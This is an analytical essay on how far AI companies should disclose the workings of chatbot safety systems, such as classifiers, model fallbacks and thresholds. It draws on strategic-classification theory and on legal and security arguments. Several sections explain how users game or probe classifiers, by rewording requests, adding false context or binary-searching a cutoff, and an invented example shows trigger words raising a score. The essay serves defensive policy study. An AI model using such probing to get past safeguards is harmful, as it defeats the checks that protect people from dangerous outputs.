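# How much of an AI safety system's logic to disclose to users, and how that should vary by user

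## What can be disclosed about a safety system, and to whom

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse some requests, answer others only in part and hand some to a different model. A product's safety system is everything that limits its behaviour to prevent harm: written rules, trained refusals, automated detectors, switches between models and measures against accounts. The companies that run these products must decide how much of the system to explain, and to whom. An explanation lets a user understand a refusal and object if it was a mistake, but it can also show someone else how to get a dangerous request through.

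Suppose a pharmacology student revising for an exam asks a chatbot why atropine relieves some symptoms of poisoning by organophosphate pesticides but not the muscle weakness. The answer, which concerns two types of receptor, is in textbooks. But nerve agents inhibit the same enzyme as these pesticides, so an automated detector may fail to distinguish the student's question from a dangerous request.

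### The parts of a safety system

Before the student types anything, the company may have put the account under stricter or looser limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a published report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes two examples. The model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. Users OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18 get tighter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and sexual content.

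The model also receives a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company or developer gives it before the user's first message. Developers build their own applications on a model, usually through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, notes that users may not be aware of any instructions from OpenAI or the developer. If the student is using a university's tutoring app, the university's restrictions may apply in addition to OpenAI's, and the student may not see either.

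The input classifier comes next. A classifier is an automated detector that scores a request or answer and triggers a safeguard when the score passes a threshold. It may process far more than the student's sentence. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks on Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable public models of 2026, also cover memory, files and search results. An attached file of lecture notes on nerve agents could therefore trigger a block that the typed question alone would not. Running strong classifiers on every message takes a lot of compute, so developers arrange them in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents a design in which lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional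 Classifiers*, the first stage is a probe that uses little compute and examines the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text.

If the question passes, the model's training shapes the reply. The model may refuse. On subjects with both harmful and legitimate uses, OpenAI wants it to give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions or calculations. An answer partially complies when it gives general information but leaves out usable detail without saying so. The student might receive an accurate paragraph about receptors without suspecting that the model left anything out.

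An output classifier checks the reply as the model produces it. According to OpenAI, in some higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, a suspicious pattern of activations pauses the text on the screen while a second check determines whether the content is harmful. The text then resumes or stops for good. The student could mistake a false alarm for a slow connection.

The system can send a flagged request to a different model, usually a less capable or more cautious one, instead of refusing it. This is called a fallback. In Claude Fable 5, flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5, and flagged requests about offensive hacking go to Claude Opus 4.8. The company may also take enforcement action later, after reviewing an account's behaviour over time. The possible results OpenAI lists include extra monitoring, a stricter setting, suspension, a ban, and an invitation to apply for trusted access, a programme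 that relaxes some safeguards for users the company has identified or vetted. Each of these results affects the account check on the next request.

### Why harmless questions set off safeguards

The student's flagged question is a false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard treats as harmful. Some false positives are errors, but companies also choose to have them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. A wider margin blocks more harmless requests, as happened in June 2026 when Anthropic trained a new classifier against one reported way around its cybersecurity safeguards. The classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

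The closest real case to the student's problem is in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Most educational questions now pass, but toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback. A question about antidotes to a poison is close to the boundary between the two groups.

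A low refusal rate still affects many people. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of requests in real traffic, or 500 in every million. That figure includes both correct and mistaken refusals, and users cannot tell which kind they received.

### Rules, notice, reason and mechanism

A company can disclose four things about a safety system. Rule disclosure means telling people in advance what the system will and will not do. Notice means telling a user that a safeguard has just acted on their request. Giving a reason means identifying the rule or category that caused the safeguard to act. Mechanism disclosure means explaining how detection works, such as which signals and thresholds it uses.

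Users can know a safety system's rule and still not know when it is applied to them. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, announced that suspicious traffic to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex could be sent to the less capable GPT-5.2. At that point, only an early test version of one command-line program displayed a message when this happened, though other programs were due to follow within days.

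Users may also be told that a safety system acted without being told why, and secrecy is not always the cause. GPT-6 Astra has a monitor that can pause a conversation if it detects signs that the AI is exceeding the user's instructions. OpenAI cannot always explain the pause in detail afterwards, because it has promised some customers not to retain their data.

Both rules and mechanisms can be disclosed in more or less detail. An outline of the stages in a classifier system reveals much less than the score at which one of them triggers. OpenAI publishes the outline for Astra but withholds details that could help attackers. Rules can also be too detailed to publish, because, as OpenAI points out, a detailed policy against revealing hazardous information may itself contain some. For example, a full list of the compounds that a model must not discuss would help a poisoner.

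Withholding a rule is different from lying about it. The October 2025 *Model Spec* illustrates this with a hidden instruction never to use a certain word. If a user asks whether the instructions contain that word, "yes" would reveal the secret and "no" would be a lie, so the model should decline to answer. OpenAI permits an untruth only as a last resort, when it is strictly necessary to protect information explicitly designated as confidential or when a user is clearly trying in bad faith to extract the instructions. Silence can also mislead, as in another of the document's examples, where a developer has ordered metric units only and a user asks for a distance in miles. Replying in kilometres without mentioning the conflict counts as a violation. OpenAI has since revised the document, and its *Model Release Notes* record a new section in August 2026 called "Be clear about capabilities and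 limits".

The hard cases are hidden interventions, in which a safeguard changes the answer without notifying the user. If the student chose the stronger model but the weaker one wrote the reply, a label naming the stronger model is false even if every sentence in the reply is true.

### What the student would read

The wordings below are invented. Each row isolates one kind of disclosure, though a company could combine them.

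| Disclosure | What the student reads | What a person with bad intent learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | A normal-looking answer, vaguer than the stronger model would have given | Nothing from the words, though a comparison with other answers may expose the change |
| Rules | On a help page, before asking: "This model answers questions about health and basic biology. A less capable model handles toxicology." | Which subject to disguise, but not whether a given disguise works |
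| Notice | "A safeguard acted on this message, so a different model wrote the reply." | This wording fails. If a second wording brings no notice, it has probably passed |
| Reason | "The safeguard acted because the message appeared to concern toxicology." | Which of several safeguards stands in the way |
| Mechanism | "The message scored 0.71 and the limit is 0.65. The words 'organophosphate' and 'poisoning' raised the score most." | Which words to replace, and how far the score has to fall |

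Each further disclosure helps the two readers by different amounts. Notice helps the student a great deal, because the student then knows to check the answer elsewhere and has something to complain about. The reason lets the student complain specifically that the question was about an antidote. The score of 0.71 is of little use to the student except for rewording the question until it passes, and a poisoner would use it in the same way. An outside reviewer might value the score far more, since it would expose a classifier that reacts to the word "poisoning" whatever the context.

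### Gaming, probing and the case for telling people

Gaming a safety system means changing how a request or person looks to it, but not the real purpose, to get a more favorable decision. Anthropic expects this in biology, where sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A poisoner who poses as a pharmacology student and writes "this is for my exam" is gaming the system. A real student who writes this is giving true context, but the classifier receives the same words from both.

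Probing means sending repeated requests to learn a rule from the system's responses. Each notice gives the user a yes-or-no result. If the possible wordings of a request could be ranked from bland to explicit, ten results would locate the cut-off among about a thousand wordings, since 2^10 = 1,024. Real classifiers also depend on context, so the search is messier. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic gave the risk of probing as a reason for initially hiding some limits on Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company reversed the policy amid accusations of sabotage.

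Innocent users and people probing a safety system often start the same way, by editing a message and trying again. Anthropic tells people whose conversation has switched models that this often helps, which is sensible advice for innocent users.

Instead of hiding the notice, a company can penalise attempts. Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology classifiers block before any output appears. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks, and justifies it by the low rate of false positives in that category. A student whose request is blocked by mistake may also be charged. OpenAI counts repeated attempts against an account. It also argues that a person trying to cause severe biological harm would probably need tailored help across many steps, so it is less concerned about a single reply that gets past one layer. By that reasoning, a single leaked yes-or-no result matters little compared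 with a long run of them.

Knowing how a safety system works is especially useful to an attacker. OpenAI gave its own red-teamers, the people and programs that attack a system to test it, access to the model's hidden reasoning and to internal safeguard policies, and judged that this gave them a significant advantage in finding weaknesses.

But disclosure helps users understand and trust a safety system, and lets them appeal its decisions. A user who does not know that a safeguard acted may take a weaker answer for the best one available, and cannot contest the decision. Anthropic also relies on reports of wrongly blocked requests to narrow its classifiers, and users do not report blocks they did not notice. Secrecy meant to protect a classifier's threshold can therefore also leave its mistakes uncorrected.

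### Which users, and what evidence

How much to disclose depends on the user. Different rules may apply to a child, and a long explanation may not help them. Someone in a crisis may need immediate help more than an explanation of why the model declined. Expertise also matters, because a chemist would understand "molecular design" as a reason but a layperson might not.

A person's role affects what a safety system can show them. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users of Anthropic's own apps see a notice and a label after a fallback, while developers using the API get a stop reason, which is a code for software to process. The developer decides whether to tell their customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar difference. People using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may get to review an action that the misalignment monitor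 has paused, while a task sent through the API just stops.

Verified identity is harder to fake than other signals about a user. Anyone can type "I am a pharmacology student", but a company that has checked the claim can safely explain more. Checking requires collecting identity data, and it shuts out people who cannot or will not supply it.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how much to disclose. Mathematical models can show when secrecy helps, given assumptions about how hard it is for people to change how they appear to the system, but they cannot show that those assumptions hold for chatbots. Legal and ethical arguments bear on what a company owes its users, even where no one has measured the effects. Field studies track how people behave after they learn a rule when real money or benefits are at stake, usually in settings far from AI. Experiments with chatbot refusals can isolate the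 effect of a single sentence of explanation, though mostly on volunteers who want nothing dangerous. Company documents show what a firm has promised to disclose, which may differ from what users see on their screens. A documented case proves that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. People who intend serious harm are largely missing from this evidence because they seldom volunteer for studies, and the companies that catch them have reason to keep the details private.

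## Mathematical models of revealing or hiding a rule

Computer scientists study gaming under the name strategic classification. Their models show when a designer gains by publishing a rule and when by hiding it. Publishing here means disclosing the whole rule, down to the exact cutoff, so it includes mechanism disclosure. Most of the examples concern loans, admissions and hiring.

### The game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so a school might want to use it to select students. But books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could fill an attic with unread books.

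The model turns this into a game with two players. Jury, the designer, publishes a rule f that gives each person +1 (accept) or −1 (refuse). There is also a true classification h, which gives +1 to those who ought to be accepted. Contestant, the person being judged, sees f and may change from their real features x to other features y, at a cost c(x, y). Contestant picks the y that makes f(y) − c(x, y) as large as possible. If Δ(x) stands for that choice, the payoffs are:

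- Jury: Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))], the share of people who get the right decision after they have changed
- Contestant: E[f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))], the average result minus the average cost of changing

Contestant gains 2 by going from −1 to +1, so it moves only if moving costs less than 2. Hardt and colleagues assume that Contestant does not move if the cost is exactly 2. Jury plays first and can work out how Contestant would respond to any rule, so it chooses the rule that gives the best results after that response.

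### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot's classifier scores each request from 0 to 10 for apparent legitimacy, and requests that start at 6 or higher deserve an answer. Users' initial scores are spread evenly over the scale. An answer is worth 2 units to each user, who can raise the score by rewording the request, adding context or inventing a purpose. The effort of adding each point reduces the user's net benefit by 1 unit.

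The company sets the cutoff at 6 and publishes it. A user at 5 spends 1 unit of effort to reach it, because an answer is worth 2. A user at 3 would need 3 units and gives up. Everyone above 4 gets an answer, so the system wrongly answers the users between 4 and 6, who make up 20% of the total.

The company can fix this by moving the cutoff to 8. Now only users above 6 can reach it with less than 2 points of effort, which is the result the company wanted. But honest users between 6 and 8 now need one point of effort on average to get an answer that would have taken them none if nobody gamed the system. The usual measure of this is the social burden, the average effort deserving users need to be accepted. Here it is 0.5, because half of the deserving users need one point on average and the other half start above 8 and need none.

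Now let the company hide the cutoff, and let users think that 5 and 7 are equally likely.

- Users between 4 and 5 can buy a one-in-two chance of an answer, worth 1, for less than 1. They move to 5.
- Users between 5 and 6 already have that chance. Reaching 7 would make the answer certain, which is worth another 1, but it would cost them more than 1. They stay.
- Users between 6 and 7 can buy the same certainty for less than 1. They move to 7.
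- Everyone else stays.

Whether this helps the company depends on where the cutoff really is. The table ignores users who sit exactly on a boundary.

| Real cutoff | Errors if the cutoff is public | Errors if users think it is 5 or 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Wrong answers to users from 3 to 6 (30%) | Wrong answers to users from 4 to 6 (20%) |
| 6 | Wrong answers to users from 4 to 6 (20%) | None |
| 7 | Wrong answers to users from 5 to 6 (10%) | None |
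| 8 | None | Wrong refusals of users from 6 to 8 (20%) |

Secrecy helps a lenient rule by making it harder to game, but it undermines a strict rule, which works only if honest people know how far they have to move. With a hidden cutoff of 8, honest users between 6 and 7 make the effort to reach 7 and are still refused, while those between 7 and 8 do nothing because they think they are safe. Honest users can lose out even in the error-free rows. If the real cutoff is 6, those between 6 and 7 make the effort to move up half a point on average when they would have passed anyway.

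### When people have to guess

The bottom row of the table is a small version of a problem studied in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021). An "optimistic firm" builds a rule strict enough to withstand gaming by users who know it, then keeps the rule secret. Users form an estimate of the rule, written f̂, from some other people's features and results. The firm hopes that users with a good estimate will behave much as they would if they knew the rule.

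The price of opacity is the error rate when people respond to their estimate of the rule minus the error rate when they respond to the real rule, or err(f, f̂) − err(f, f). It is 20 percentage points for the hidden cutoff of 8 and −20 percentage points for the hidden cutoff of 6. Ghalme and colleagues also find cases where it is negative.

"Strategic Classification in the Dark" proves that secrecy increases the error rate, an increase it calls the price of opacity, whenever the people whose result depends on whether they know the rule make up a share of the population more than twice the public rule's error rate. Secrecy can correct only mistakes that the public rule would have made, so the share of people it corrects cannexceed the public error rate, and everyone else in the group is newly misclassified. The paper also shows that everyone in this group would have been accepted under the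 public rule and is refused under the secret one.

The system can wrongly refuse honest users even when they estimate the cutoff closely. Suppose the cutoff is 8 and users believe it is 7.9. The two cutoffs disagree about only 1% of users. But people who game a rule move just far enough to pass, so everyone who moves stops at 7.9, and the system wrongly refuses all the honest users between 6 and 8. If users guess 8.1 instead, the system wrongly refuses only the honest users between 6 and 6.1, who don't move because they think the cutoff is out of reach. Guessing slightly low is therefore about twenty times as harmful here as guessing slightly high.

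The same thing happened in simulations by Ghalme and colleagues. In an artificial population judged on one score, the extra error from hiding the rule levelled off at about 30 percentage points once each user had seen about 100 examples, although users' estimates of the rule were already close to exact after about 30 examples. The team also simulated applicants' behaviour using 20,222 records from the lending site Prosper. Secrecy raised the error rate by about nine percentage points when applicants had few examples, and by about four even when each had 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants were refused loans they would have got under a public rule.

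Prosper's data included a social network, which let the team follow individual cases. One applicant's original application would have been approved. But nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and lost the loan. People with few or unrepresentative contacts do worst under a secret rule. This matters for chatbots too, because only some users belong to communities that share tips.

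These losses depend on the firm not knowing what people will guess. If the firm can predict their guess, f̂, it can account for it when choosing the rule and avoid much of the loss.

### Telling part of the truth

A company can also say something true but incomplete about its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models a designer who announces a set of possible rules that must include the real one. People start with shared beliefs about which rule is in use, eliminate the rules that the announcement excludes, and act on the updated probabilities.

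In one of their examples, scores run from 0 to 2, and people who start at 1.9 or above are qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to a person's payoff, and each point by which they raise their score subtracts 1. The designer sets the cutoff at 2, the highest available. If the cutoff is public, everyone above 1 can gain by reaching it, and 45% of people are wrongly accepted. Suppose instead that people believe there is a 90% chance that the cutoff is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, and the designer confirms only that it is one of these. An unqualified person at 1.5 then moves to 1.8 and is refused, because going on to 2 would subtract another 0.2 from their payoff and add only 0.1 in expected benefit. Only people above 1.9 gain by moving to 2, so the system makes no mistakes.

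The announcement is entirely true, but it works because people hold a badly mistaken belief that the designer knows about and does not correct. It also depends on the ceiling of 2. A designer who could set a public cutoff of 2.9 would get the same decisions without misleading anyone, though qualified people would have to pay more.

The effect of a vague announcement depends heavily on how people deal with uncertainty. In the chatbot example, the real cutoff is 6. If the company says only that it is between 5 and 7, and users think every value in that range is equally likely, each added point raises the chance of an answer by at most a half. That increase is worth 1 to the user, but the added point also costs 1. Nobody gains by moving, so nobody moves, and the system makes no errors. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that a range stops all movement if it is at least as wide as the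 farthest distance people would be willing to move.

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume instead that people prepare for the worst case. If these users are told that the cutoff is between 5 and 7, they aim for 7. Everyone who starts between 5 and 7 moves to 7, so the system wrongly answers those who started between 5 and 6. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that hiding only the cutoff has the same effect on decisions as making movement take more effort. In this example, it is as if each point took 2 units of effort instead of 1. To keep out everyone below 6, the company would have to raise the top of the range to 8, and honest users would then spend as much effort as they did when the public cutoff was 8.

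A designer can gain more by being vague about what the rule looks for. Hikri and Rosenfeld give the example of a firm that announces a coding interview on either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. A candidate who is good at only one must study the other or risk being tested on it, while a candidate who is good at both doesn't need to study. On artificial data designed to suit the method, a standard rule built to withstand gaming was right 88.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99.2% when the designer could announce three possible rules and use one.

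They also tested simulated behaviour on employment records from Alabama. Accuracy stopped improving at a moderate amount of vagueness, even when the designer could use more. Most relevant to companies, the accuracy of a rule trained for full disclosure and made vague afterwards soon fell to about 50%, no better than chance on that data. A designer who wants to be vague therefore has to plan for it when building the rule. Adding vagueness afterwards is another form of the optimistic firm's mistake.

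Companies may also care more about one kind of error than the other. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for rules based on a single score with a cutoff at least as strict as the true standard, publishing the rule results in the fewest wrongful refusals of any truthful announcement. They also prove that, for such rules, saying nothing never results in more wrongful acceptances than publishing, and may result in fewer. A company therefore has reason to publish if it worries about blocking students, and to keep quiet if it worries about a single dangerous answer. However, a partial announcement sometimes results in fewer wrongful acceptances than either.

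### Rules that change over time

Companies retrain their classifiers, and people remember how the old ones behaved. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a designer who judges one person after another and may change the rule each time. If the rule is hidden, people respond to a weighted average of past rules. The weights depend on a number γ between 0 and 1. When γ is near 0, people go mainly by the most recent past rule, and when it is near 1, they give old rules almost as much weight as new ones.

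Hiding the rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is a factor of ten when γ is 0.9. Even after the designer finds the right rule, it keeps giving wrong results until users forget the old rules and stop adapting to them. Announcing the change would end the problem immediately.

Hiding a rule also makes it harder for the designer to learn. Someone who can see that they will be refused under a public rule whatever they do has no reason to change their features, so the designer sees their real ones and can learn from a mistaken refusal. If the rule is hidden, that person may change their features and still be refused. The designer then has to consider every set of original features that could have led to the observed ones, and the worst-case number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of these possibilities.

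These bounds apply to the worst possible sequence of people and to designers who do not randomise. Shao and colleagues also assume that some rule would judge everyone correctly after people had responded to it, and that the designer learns after each decision whether it was right. A chatbot company seldom finds out what a user meant to do, and a perfect rule may not exist. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that when a policy is so complex that no algorithm can decide every case, any filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof counts possible texts, so it doesn't show how many of the blocked ones anyone would want.

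A designer can also choose the rule at random. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, find that it then matters who sees which rule was drawn. In their model, an adversary chooses which person arrives next, trying to cause mistakes, while the person who arrives wants only to be accepted. The designer draws each round's rule at random from a set of candidates.

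When the designer draws a rule at random, the adversary who chooses which person arrives should not see the drawn rule in advance, because it could then always send someone whom that rule would misjudge. The arriving person should see the rule, because the designer can predict how somebody who knows it will respond. If people know only the odds of each rule, the designer's mistakes can be a multiple of those made by the best fixed rule, and the multiple grows with the number of other appearances a person can adopt. If people see the drawn rule before they respond, the designer can do almost as well as the best fixed rule over time. Against an adversary who plans the whole sequence beforehand, the number of extra mistakes over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), which for a million rounds is on the order of 10,000, or 1% of rounds.

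Two features of this result make it hard to copy in a chatbot. First, the algorithm behind the T^(2/3) figure occasionally accepts everyone, in randomly chosen rounds, because people who are sure to pass show their real features. No company could answer every question about nerve agents, even occasionally. A standard alternative avoids these rounds, but its losses grow much faster with the number of candidate rules. Second, the model requires the adversary and the applicant to be different people. A poisoner who writes their own requests is both, and would be able to read the published draw before writing one.

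### How well the models fit chatbots

All these models depend on what users want. A strategic user wants a particular result for themselves, and an adversarial one wants the system to fail. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, show that an adversary is the extreme case of a strategic opponent, one who gains from every error. Preparing for that extreme reduces accuracy when there is no attack. In their experiments, an image classifier trained to resist any attack was 79.8% accurate on unaltered pictures, compared with 93.1% for one trained without attacks in mind.

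A chatbot's dangerous users fall between full adversaries and harmless users who reword a request to get an answer. A poisoner gains if a harmful request looks harmless, but gains nothing if the system refuses a pharmacology student. The company can therefore ignore tricks that make innocent requests look harmful, which a full adversary would also use. But a poisoner who succeeds causes harm, whereas a student who rewords a question until it passes gets an answer the company wanted to give. Both want the answer, and *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of 480 people, found that users preferred full answers whether their motives were benign or malicious.

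The worked example made this too easy by giving deserving users higher starting scores. Often the student and the poisoner will type the same sentence, and then no cutoff, public or secret, can separate them. They may also value the answer differently. Suppose a poisoner starts at 3 and is willing to work for 6 more points. A public cutoff has to be at 9 to keep the poisoner out, so honest users who would work for only 2 points now need to start above 7. Those who start between 6 and 7 lose their answers because the poisoner is more determined.

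The model works even less well when rewording is easy. If a language model can rephrase a request in seconds, each point might take 0.1 units of effort instead of 1. Anyone can then go from 0 to 10 with 1 unit of effort, so no public cutoff works. Hiding the cutoff doesn't help, because users who think it is 5 or 7 will write for 7, since the extra points take almost no effort. If the real cutoff is 6 or 7, everybody gets in.

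So the choice of what to detect can matter more than the choice of what to disclose. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, and noted that a spammer who removes a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. Some parts of a dangerous request are similarly hard to remove. A poisoner can easily drop the word "poison" or claim to have an exam, but someone who needs exact quantities has to ask for them, unless they can split the request into parts that look harmless. Publishing a rule against giving those quantities therefore carries fairly little risk, much less than publishing the list of words that a classifier treats as suspicious.

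A company also can't count on finding a fix for text like moving the cutoff to 8, which worked because the example had a single scale. Hardt and colleagues prove that a designer can efficiently find a nearly optimal public rule if costs are separable, which roughly means that each appearance has its own cost, however a person gets there. For costs in general, they prove that even a good approximation is NP-hard to find, so no efficient method works in every case unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. The models also assume that the costs are known, and a field experiment in Kenya set out to measure them.

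Probing weakens the case for secrecy further. In the worked example, one request with a score of 5 shows whether the cutoff is 5 or 7. Hardt and colleagues add that a secret rule may also leak. Security engineers have a related maxim, Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay safe even when its design is known. Suppose the real cutoff is 6 and only dishonest users probe. Those scoring between 4 and 6 get in, just as they would under a public rule, while honest users between 6 and 7 still raise their scores unnecessarily. Penalties for repeated attempts can change this by discouraging probing.

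The models' standard measure of success may be their least suitable feature for AI safety. Jury's payoff counts every error equally, so a public cutoff of 6 and a hidden cutoff of 8 score the same, each misjudging 20% of users. But the public cutoff's errors are all wrong answers, while the hidden cutoff's are all wrong refusals. If one wrong answer does as much harm as a thousand wrong refusals, the public cutoff is a thousand times worse. For dangers on that scale, a positive price of opacity is a weak argument for publishing the rule, because the extra errors from hiding it may all be wrong refusals.

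That reasoning still has to include the harm refusals do, and *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* warns against assuming they are harmless. A blocked output may be a warning or a remedy, as in the case of the student, who was asking about an antidote.

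## Arguments from security, law and ethics

In models of strategic classification, the value of secrecy depends on the errors it causes or prevents. These models cannot show whether a company owes its users an explanation, or whether a secret safeguard deceives them. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers debated secret rules long before chatbots existed, and some of their arguments apply to AI safety systems better than others.

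### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. The most famous is that an army should come to no harm if the enemy learns its method. Tel Aviv University's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the requirement in French and English. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, shortened it to "The enemy knows the system." The only secret should be the key, a short piece of information that the sender and receiver share.

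The reasons are practical. Secrets are hard to keep and algorithms are hard to change, as METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security* explains. Designers also make small mistakes that ruin a cipher, and outsiders are more likely to find them if they can study the method. A key is easy to change, and an army that loses one can replace it the same day with one that works just as well.

A classifier has nothing that works like a cryptographic key. The closest thing is its threshold, which is a poor secret. A modern 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, and a wrong guess doesn't reveal how close it was, whereas each answer or refusal from a classifier helps an attacker narrow down the threshold. The threshold is also hard to replace. A new random key protects a message as well as the old one did, but lowering a threshold from 0.65 to 0.55 blocks more students. Retraining the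 whole classifier is closer to changing the key, but the new version has to separate the same harmful requests from the same harmless ones, so a disguised request that fooled the old version may fool the new one too.

A company might not want to publish its mechanism because, once attackers have it, the company can't restore security by issuing a new key. But every request reveals a little about the mechanism, so secrecy is unreliable protection. Kerckhoffs told designers to plan as if the enemy had the method. A company can do this by testing its safeguards against people who know exactly how they work, while still withholding details that would save an attacker time. Outside testers have repeatedly found ways past AI safeguards whose general design was public, though some safeguards took far more effort to bypass than others.

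### When disclosure helps the defender

Soldiers have a different tradition, with the slogan "loose lips sink ships". The American law professor Peter Swire asked when the soldiers are right and when the engineers are. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his 2004 answer, which distinguishes four cases by how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The last column adds examples from chatbots.

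| Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Swire's name for the case | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Open source | The general rules on what the model will refuse |
| High | Low | Military | The threshold and the words that raise a score most |
| High | High | Information sharing | A new way around safeguards that several companies need to block |
| Low | Low | Public domain | The fact that the product has a classifier |

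How much attackers gain depends partly on how often they can try. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compared a hidden pit with a hidden camera. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser. But anyone who avoids it, or sees a companion fall in, knows where it is and can post the location online. The owner can restore the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones at unpredictable times. A camera needs no such effort, because a trespasser can pass it many times without learning it is there. The 2004 model includes a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) identifies surveillance as a case where secrecy helps the defender a great deal.

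A user who sees a refusal can try another way to get the answer. Hidden interventions, such as secretly weakening an answer, are appealing because they are as hard to notice as quiet monitoring of an account. But they affect innocent users very differently. Monitoring reduces an innocent user's privacy somewhat but doesn't change the answers they get, whereas a secretly weakened answer gives them something worse than they asked for.

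How much defenders gain from public disclosure depends on who they are. In Swire's model, an army gains little because it can identify the people on its own side, brief them privately and order them to fix a weakness. The makers of widely used software often can't do this, so they have to tell everyone in order to reach the people who need to install the fix.

AI companies fall between the two. Like hackers, their attackers can try repeatedly with little effort. But the defence is centralized, as in an army, because the company runs the classifier and can change it for everybody at once. Users who know the threshold can't fix the classifier themselves. They can report its mistakes, but to do that they need to know when it has acted and why. Outside reviewers might improve the design, but the company knows who they are and can brief them privately. The software case fits better when a company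 releases a model for anyone to download and run, because the company then no longer controls the defences.

Research on software security offers some evidence on the risk of disclosing specifics. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that, compared with limited disclosure, full public disclosure of software flaws raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population. Because a software flaw is a specific weakness, this result applies much more to disclosing a safety system's thresholds and trigger words than to disclosing its general rules.

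### Rules for the public and rules for officials

Legal philosophers start from what people are entitled to know about the rules applied to them. In Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964), a king named Rex fails to make law in eight ways. One is writing a code but keeping it secret, and his subjects resent him for judging them by rules they can't discover.

Fuller's reasons for publishing laws that most people never read apply well to a usage policy that few users open. Even if only one person in a hundred reads a rule, nobody can tell in advance who that will be, and others copy the people who know it. Publication also lets people criticise a bad rule and check whether officials follow it. Rex also fails by publishing one rule and enforcing another. A company comes close to this if it announces a ban on weapons advice but deliberately blocks some harmless chemistry questions too, without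 disclosing this safety margin. Anthropic did disclose its margin.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice. People choosing principles for a society must choose ones that everybody can know, and can know that everybody else knows. This excludes principles that work only while people don't know about them. A secret threshold can pass a modest version of this test, because the safeguard will still work after a company announces that the threshold exists.

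A critic could reply that the threshold is the real rule, since it determines who gets an answer. A hidden speed camera detects drivers who break a public limit, but a hidden threshold also stops people who have broken no rule. That is a good reason to publish how often the threshold stops such people, which doesn't reveal where it is set.

Fuller and Rawls were writing about states, which can imprison people and are hard to leave. Someone whose chatbot refuses a question can often try a competitor or a library. Fuller's and Rawls's arguments therefore support a weaker duty to disclose for AI companies, though that duty grows as people come to depend on the product.

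Neither philosopher says much about telling different groups different things. The clearest theory of that is in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (Dan-Cohen, 1984), which builds on Jeremy Bentham's observation that a law against stealing and a law telling judges to hang thieves are two laws, addressed to different people. Dan-Cohen, a legal scholar, imagines the public and the officials in two soundproof rooms. Lawmakers send the public conduct rules, which guide what people do, and send the officials decision rules, which guide how they judge. He calls this acoustic separation.

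His main example is duress, a defense for someone who committed a crime under threat. If people know about the defense, some may give in too easily. Without it, courts punish people for yielding to pressure that the judge might have yielded to as well. Soundproof rooms remove the dilemma because lawmakers can give the public a strict rule and tell the judges to be merciful.

In practice, the public and officials can each hear messages meant for the other, but Dan-Cohen argues that some messages still reach one group more readily. He argues that much of criminal law can be understood as using this difference. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) describes how judges could boldly declare that ignorance of the law is no excuse, while excusing some defendants who did not know the law in technical language that only lawyers follow.

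In a chatbot, the usage policy contains conduct rules, while the instructions to the model, the classifier and the company's reviewers are decision rules. Using Dan-Cohen's thought experiment, the company can imagine each audience in a sealed room and ask which rooms it would send each piece of information to, and why. By this test, the classifier's threshold goes to engineers and auditors but not to users.

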